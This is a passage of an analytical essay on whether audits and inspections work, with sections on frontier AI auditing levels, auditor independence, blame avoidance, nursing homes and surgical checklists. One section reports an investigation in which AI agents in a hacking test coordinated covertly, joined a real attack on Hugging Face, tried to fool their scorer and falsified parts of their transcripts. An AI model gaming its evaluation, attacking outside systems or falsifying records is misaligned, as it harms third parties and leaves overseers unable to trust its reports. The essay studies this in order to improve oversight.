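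The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more careful than its documents. But an auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its written promises cannot make up for missing ones. If a framework commits the company to "consider" extra safeguards for a dangerous model, the auditor can confirm from the minutes that managers considered them and give the company a clean report, even if it added none.

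The benefit of such an audit depends on how good the framework is. If a company follows its framework in a share *c* of cases, and following it prevents a share *e* of serious incidents, then the company prevents *c* × *e* of them. In a hypothetical example, an audit raises *c* from 70% to 95%. If the framework is weak and *e* is 20%, the share of incidents prevented rises from 14% to 19%. If the framework is strong and *e* is 80%, the share rises from 56% to 76%, which is four times the gain. Nobody has measured *c* or *e* for a real company.

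*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors also compare companies with regulations and industry best practice. This comparison would catch a framework that falls behind its competitors', but it would not help much where the whole industry does badly. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own tests.

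### Four levels of assurance

Two honest audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, so that readers would know how much the auditors saw and what they had to take on trust.

| Level | Time | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without its filters, plus some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
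| 2. Moderate | Several months | Samples of training records, internal safety cases, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Carelessness, and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
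| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the computer hardware, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At level 1, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, much like the backchecks in Gujarat, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. At both levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

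Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026. These sums are small for the largest AI companies, so access is the harder problem. A company that lets outsiders inspect its most valuable models risks theft, so the proposal includes secure rooms on company premises and legal penalties for leaks. Under the proposal, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

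The levels describe what auditors can see, but auditors don't always read what they have access to. QinetiQ had access to the Nimrod reports and signed off the safety case without reading them. Nobody has yet measured how many faults auditors find at each level. Researchers could do this by planting faults in a company's records, with its managers' permission.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what deep access involves. That July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a system meant for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were mostly trying to learn how to fool the program that would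 score their work.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

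The visit was originally going to last two days. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted how incomplete this set was, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a much larger one. To test whether the new set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR significantly revised its findings after each return visit, so stopping after two days would have produced a much less reliable report.

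The researchers could not have read all the transcripts themselves. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens (words or parts of words), probably an underestimate, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could. One AI agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software but did not make clear that the code was malicious.

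GPT-5.6 Sol was also implicated, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them while testing ways to fool the scorer. A model from another developer would have had less obvious reason to protect the agents, although OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its records. The investigators could also have planted invented misconduct in the transcripts to see how much of it the AI reader reported.

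METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost. OpenAI also raised the investigators' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The extra capacity made the investigation much better, but the company under investigation controlled how fast the investigators could read. A less helpful company could have slowed them down without refusing them anything.

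OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with METR, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned repairs were adequate. An auditor under the Accord would have to answer questions like these. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, but METR had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims.

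OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the terms. METR said that it had marked every important removal. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgements during editing, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, required by law if necessary.

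That criticism describes the terms fairly, but OpenAI did bring in investigators during its own inquiry and gave them more data than it first offered. It cooperated voluntarily, though, and investigators will most need access at companies that are reluctant to give it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The Accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire a firm that helped design its controls, and both could say they had kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but her description of the gap is accurate.

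An auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more honestly under a package of changes that included assigning them at random and paying them from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for research into payment systems that do not depend on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. At level 3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

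Auditors can't easily spread their work among many clients in such a small industry. In other fields, an auditor's independence may be questioned if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and did no other work, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

METR refuses payment from the companies, which removes one source of pressure. But by its own account, its work still depends on good relationships with them, because an evaluator that loses access can do little. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure more than a change in who pays.

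The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have their reputations to protect, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen already had a valuable reputation when it approved the accounts, and its collapse came too late to help Enron's investors.

Few people know enough to audit a frontier AI company, and many of those who do have worked for one or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks if a long waiting period would leave too few experts. Experts in this field often change employers. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves do not show that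 anyone's advice was biased, but they make it hard to find an expert with no reason to favour a past or future employer.

The people proposing the new system also have interests in it. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all gain work or influence from more auditing. Their cost estimates and proposed qualifications for auditors therefore deserve close scrutiny, but these interests are a poor reason to reject the proposal, since people who have tried to audit AI companies are most likely to know the obstacles.

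### Who should set the standards

Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practice. They have the expertise and can update the standards quickly, but they would be setting the standards for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The non-profit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

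Such a board would be most useful if its inspectors repeated some of the auditors' tests and published how often their results differed from the auditors'. It would have to recruit enough experts to do this from the same small group that the auditors and the companies hire from.

Private standards are already appearing. Desai praises a service offered jointly by AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Repeated testing is better than a yearly certificate, but a business that earns money from each certificate has a reason to keep the standard easy enough for its customers to meet.

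### Could verification narrow what companies answer for?

Auditors need claims they can check. "Our model will not help anyone build a biological weapon" is hard to verify, but "our filter blocked 99% of the requests on this list" is easy. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to replace the broad promise with the narrow one. If someone later builds a weapon using the model's answer to a request that was not on the list, the company can say that its claim was true and that an independent auditor confirmed it.

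Power's idea of auditability predicts this, because the need for something to check partly determines what counts as performance. The resulting limits can also protect people from blame, as the narrow scope of Bureau Veritas's audit did after Rana Plaza.

Supporters of auditing reply that unaudited claims are worse than audited ones. Without an audit, a company can make both the broad promise and the narrow claim, and outsiders can rely on neither. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework". METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports their argument, because METR relied on figures missing from the public version.

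The reply is convincing as long as the audit adds to a company's responsibilities rather than replaces them. Legislators could help by deciding which claims an auditor must check, instead of leaving the choice to the company, and by making clear that a favourable audit is no defence if the model causes harm. Auditors could state on the first page of each report which serious risks they did not examine. METR similarly listed the questions outside its investigation, so a careful reader would not mistake its report for an endorsement of OpenAI's safeguards.

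## Why weak checks persist and what effective ones share

Of the eight cases in the table, only the Gujarat audits come with experimental evidence that changing a check improved the outcome.

| Subject of the check | Who paid | How the truth came out | What followed a bad finding | Did outcomes change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and bags at American airports | The government | Covert tests | Retraining, but slow repairs | Unknown, since attacks are very rare |
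| Conditions in clothing factories in Karachi and Dhaka | The factory or a brand | A fire and a building collapse | Repair plans with weak enforcement | Fatal hazards remained; the later Accord removed many |
| Pollution from plants in Gujarat | The plant, then a central pool | Backchecks | Severe penalties, mainly for extreme polluters | Yes, after the reform |
| Safety of the Nimrod aircraft | The Ministry of Defence | A fatal fire and an inquiry | Officials rated the hazard tolerable | No |
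| Data security at software companies | The software company | Leaked draft reports, which Delve disputes | Often nothing, as many buyers don't read the reports | Unknown |
| Bias in New York hiring software | The employer or vendor | The state repeated the city's review | No duty to act | Unknown |
| Dangerous abilities of AI models | Governments, donors or developers | Researchers traced published findings | Rarely a public response | Some repairs; overall effect unknown |
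| Safety controls at AI companies | The AI company | Too early to tell | A report to a committee of the company's board | Too early to tell |

Outsiders exposed most of the weaknesses by repeating the check, leaking its files or investigating deaths. Without such an event, an organisation can believe in a useless check for years. The psychologist James Reason (1997) describes how this can happen without cynicism. An organisation that finds a way to reduce its anxiety tends to repeat it whether or not it reduces the danger, and avoids testing whether the danger is still there. People also repeat checks that work, so refusing to run an easy test is a better sign of ritual than repetition is.

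### Protection from blame

A check can protect officials from blame after a disaster even if it did nothing to prevent it. They can point to the procedure they set up, or blame the auditor. Christopher Hood's *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (2002) puts such blame avoidance at the centre of how governments manage risk.

Suppose a minister will spend two years in a post, with a 10% chance of a disaster that would bring 100 units of blame. The minister's expected blame is 10 units. A thorough reform would halve the risk but take five years to have any effect, so expected blame would stay at 10. A new audit would leave the risk unchanged but halve the blame if disaster struck, reducing expected blame to 5. A minister who cared only about blame would choose the audit.

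The direct evidence for this theory is modest. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how six British systems of risk regulation responded to demands for more openness. Only half of them faced strong pressure. Their responses varied, and partly fitted both a theory in which organisations go through stages of trying to prevent blame and a rival theory in which they respond to outside pressure according to their own internal logic.

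The main objection is that delegating a job doesn't reliably shift the blame. In British polls from 2000 cited by Hood, 80% said that Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, should take the blame during a crisis on the railways. But when world oil prices pushed up the cost of fuel that autumn, 63% put most of the blame on the government. Fear of blame can also lead to good checks, because a minister who expects another disaster soon has a selfish reason to prevent it. The theory therefore predicts weak checks mainly where disasters are rare or reforms take longer than a politician's time in office.

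### Compliance programmes that reduce liability

Companies can have a similar motive. American law often reduces the penalties for a company's offences if it had an "effective" compliance programme, which might include an ethics code, staff training and a way to report misconduct. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective programme and that courts struggle to tell the difference afterwards.

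In a simple model, a programme pays for itself if

$$k < p \times F \times \delta$$

where *k* is its yearly cost, *p* is the yearly chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *δ* is the share of it that the programme removes. With a 5% chance of a $40 million penalty and a 60% reduction, the programme is worth $1.2 million a year. A company that spends $500,000 on it comes out $700,000 ahead, even if the programme prevents no misconduct at all. Honest companies have to buy one too, because a court may treat them harshly without it.

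Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the programmes recommended in federal sentencing guidelines deter lawbreaking, and none found that they did. One found little relationship between the ethics codes of 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. Another found no general effect on breaches of workplace safety law, but companies with more of the recommended measures had more wilful and repeated breaches. The researchers suspected that some companies used the programmes to hide managers' involvement. Companies may instead have adopted bigger programmes because they were repeatedly in trouble.

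Three studies are too few to show that such programmes fail in general, and Krawiec accepts that the evidence is limited and mixed. Ending the penalty reductions could also discourage companies from searching for misconduct, because a company that faces the same penalty whatever it does would mainly be gathering evidence against itself. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman defended reduced penalties in 1997 partly for this reason. Courts could limit the reductions to conduct that is hard to fake, such as reporting a crime before investigators discover it.

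Krawiec also blames the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes, because they benefit when clients overestimate what a vague law requires. Sellers of AI audits have a similar interest, though some declare it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market.

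### Courts that accept a policy as proof

Cosmetic programmes are worth buying only if courts reward them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that federal courts often did so in discrimination cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies and grievance procedures. Once these were common, lawyers and judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity* because the organisations that a law regulates help decide what it means.

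*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 for *deference*, in which a judge treats a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without properly examining whether it works. In a case from 2000, for example, an employee who accused her supervisor of harassment pointed out that company policy required her to report it to that same supervisor. The court still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

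In the district courts, which hear cases first, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. For each policy or procedure that a judge accepted this way, the employee's odds of winning even part of the case were about two-thirds lower. The drop was nearly as large as when a judge had examined the policy and found it adequate.

Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions cannot rule this out, but they note that the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more than conservative judges did. It also held in rulings where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. An experiment by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013) gives some independent support. White people and men who read that a company had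 diversity programmes thought it treated minorities and women more fairly, even when they also read evidence that it did not. Neither study shows how many of the employees who lost had suffered discrimination, or how judges have ruled since 1999.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's intent. Buyers who rely on a security certificate are in much the same position, since they cannot see the supplier's computers.

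### Ritualism in nursing homes

Inspectors, unlike judges, can check conditions in person, but their own rules may discourage it. In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite studied nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia over about two decades. They use *ritualism* to mean following the accepted procedures for reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. After regulators ordered one American home to set goals in its care plans, the home wrote that a resident would control "his upset and demanding behavior 2 times a day".

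American nursing home inspectors had to check about a thousand federal and state rules. The number grew because nursing homes complained that vague standards led to unfair judgements, while consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce them, so both wanted more precise rules. But with so many rules, inspectors forgot some and chose which of the others to check. One Chicago team marked every dietary standard as met because the problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of them.

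Australia had 31 broad standards at the time, and teams discussed their evidence on each one before deciding. Different inspectors who rated the same home agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.93 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was extremely low in the United States, even though its rules were more specific. More detailed instructions could even make inspectors less observant. In a trial in New York, inspectors were supposed to judge the treatment of pressure sores from the patient's chart. When one inspector watched the care itself and found a sore getting worse, the evaluators counted this as a departure from the protocol.

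Close agreement between inspectors doesn't prove that the Australian ratings were right, since a well-prepared home could fool both inspectors equally. The countries also differed in many other ways. The best evidence that ritualism is avoidable is a finding that Braithwaite and colleagues report in the same book. The use of physical restraints fell by much more than 39% in a year after inspectors went from grumbling about it to making clear that it was unacceptable.

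A study of Australian nursing homes found that compliance was 39% better two years later in homes whose inspectors had firmly disapproved of violations but treated staff with respect. Compliance worsened by about the same amount in homes whose inspectors had treated staff as wrongdoers. The study did not assign inspection styles at random, so homes already in decline may have provoked harsher inspections.

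### The surgical safety checklist

The same checklist can protect patients in one hospital and become a ritual in another. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and asking about allergies. The surgical team goes through them before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) covered eight hospitals in eight countries. After they introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. A 2014 study compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, and complications hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. At the 95% confidence level, the Ontario result is compatible with a fall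 of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving seen in 2009.

Poor use of the checklist could explain the difference. Suppose proper use prevents 47% of deaths, based on the 2009 figures, and careless use prevents none. Ontario's 8.5% fall in deaths would then mean that teams used the checklist properly in about 18% of operations. But Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and the eight hospitals in the earlier study may have improved for other reasons, such as the attention of researchers.

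Observers elsewhere have found that teams use the checklist less fully than hospitals report or records indicate. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using it was standard practice. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) collected 854 direct observations at ten hospitals and found that teams often did not comply fully. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. The study covered a single operating room, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

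Later studies of patients' outcomes tend to favour the checklist. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals began to use it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no such improvement among patients who had no surgery, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, whose other measures may have contributed to the fall.

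Other results are weaker. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, an Italian study, found fewer deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but most of the pooled studies were observational, and he rated overall confidence in the results "critically low" on a standard scale for judging the quality of such analyses.

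Together, these studies suggest that the checklist can prevent harm when teams use it properly. A law or policy that measures only whether forms are completed may not get them to do so.

### Testing five conditions for an effective check

Checks seem more likely to work when they meet five conditions: the people being checked cannot write the evidence themselves, somebody else chooses and pays the checker, the check covers the most serious hazard, another party tests the checker's work, and a bad finding has consequences. The table applies these conditions to six checks whose results are fairly well known.

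| Check | Independent evidence | Independent choice and pay | Covers the main hazard | Tests of the checker | Strong consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For extreme polluters | Pollution fell |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but not boilers | Partly, through public reports | Yes | Factories made most repairs |
| Extra inspections in Gujarat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported | For extreme polluters | Little change |
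| Social audit in Karachi | Partly | No | Yes | On paper | Weak | Fatal hazards remained |
| Nimrod safety case | No | No | Partly | On paper | No | Fatal hazard remained |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | Apparently | Not publicly | Yes | OpenAI shelved the model |

The reformed Gujarat audits and the Bangladesh Accord met nearly every condition, which is encouraging but makes it impossible to tell which ones mattered. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only six rows. The cases also became well known because of a disaster, a scandal or an unusually good study, so they are not a fair sample.

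**Consequences** are the best-supported feature of effective checks, since every check in the table that clearly changed something had a consequence attached. But penalties don't always work. In Australia, inspectors found that 45 of Bupa's 72 nursing homes failed health and safety standards. The government sanctioned 13 of them, withholding funding and banning new residents. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, cites media reports that none of this appeared to make managers act.

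Penalties can also discourage the people who have to impose them. Braithwaite and colleagues met American inspectors who thought a nursing home should probably close but responded weakly, because a lawyer's questioning in another case had exhausted them. Penalties aren't always necessary. When hospitals show doctors how their care compares with a standard, it usually improves modestly. But someone able to fix the problem must have a reason to do so.

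Independent evidence matters most when the people being checked gain from a good result. The surgical checklist is an exception. Staff fill it in themselves, but it can still protect patients because asking about an allergy may prevent a death whether or not anyone records the answer. An audit of hiring software protects people only if someone acts on the result, so false evidence does more damage there.

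**Choosing and paying inspectors independently** probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than critics of auditing often suggest. Factory auditors reported only about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them. Airport screeners don't depend on passengers for their jobs, yet they missed most of the weapons that testers carried. OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model, although outsiders cannot know how many bad results a company has overlooked.

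**Scope** limits what a check can find. An audit of pay and working hours will find weak columns only by luck. But covering a hazard doesn't guarantee that a check will catch it, as the locked exits in Karachi show. Adding every possible hazard can also make a check worse, as American nursing-home inspectors found with their thousand rules. A short list that includes the hazards most likely to kill people is better.

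Testing the checker is the best way to find out whether a check works, but somebody has to use the results. The TSA kept reporting its local teams' better figures after headquarters teams had recorded worse ones. In Karachi, an accreditation system backed the certificate but did not prevent the failure.

Regulators could separate these effects by experiment. For example, an environmental agency could test two of the conditions by randomly assigning plants to four groups: one with auditors paid from a central fund, one with backchecks, one with both and one with neither. If backchecks alone produced most of the improvement, other regulators could adopt them without changing who pays the auditors.

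### What would refute a charge of theatre?

"Theatre" can be an insult that no evidence could disprove. If screeners find more weapons, a critic can say that attackers will choose another route. If attacks stop, the critic can say that they would have stopped anyway. To make a testable claim, the critic has to name the measure and the outcome and say in advance what result would count against the charge.

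To evaluate the rule that made airport passengers remove their shoes, testers could carry dummy explosives in their shoes 200 times through checkpoints with the rule and 200 times through similar checkpoints without it. If screeners caught 60% with the rule and 20% without, the difference would be 40 percentage points, give or take about 9. That would refute the claim that the rule did little to detect shoe bombs. Finding out whether attackers would hide the bomb elsewhere would require a different trial, in which testers chose their own hiding places.

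Other cases need different evidence:

- For a security certificate, hired hackers could attack companies that had recently completed an audit and similar companies that were still waiting for one, with a lottery to decide who went first. Markedly fewer successful attacks on the audited companies would refute the charge.
- For New York's bias audits, the city could choose at random which employers to investigate first. If the gap in interview invitations between otherwise identical fictitious applicants then narrowed more at those employers, enforcement of the law would be affecting hiring.
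- For AI evaluations, it would be enough to show that developers had privately fixed most of the serious problems that evaluators reported, and had done so because of the reports.

Failing to show that a check works does not prove that it is useless. If the airport testers found detection rates of 25% and 20%, the difference would be 5 points, give or take about 8. The rule might be useless or might have a modest benefit, and only a larger trial could show which. A critic can sometimes reject a measure without a trial because its design gives it no way to work, as with a guard who admits anyone carrying a driving licence. SOC 2 reports and New York's bias audits could plausibly do some good, but nobody has yet run the comparisons that would show whether they do.
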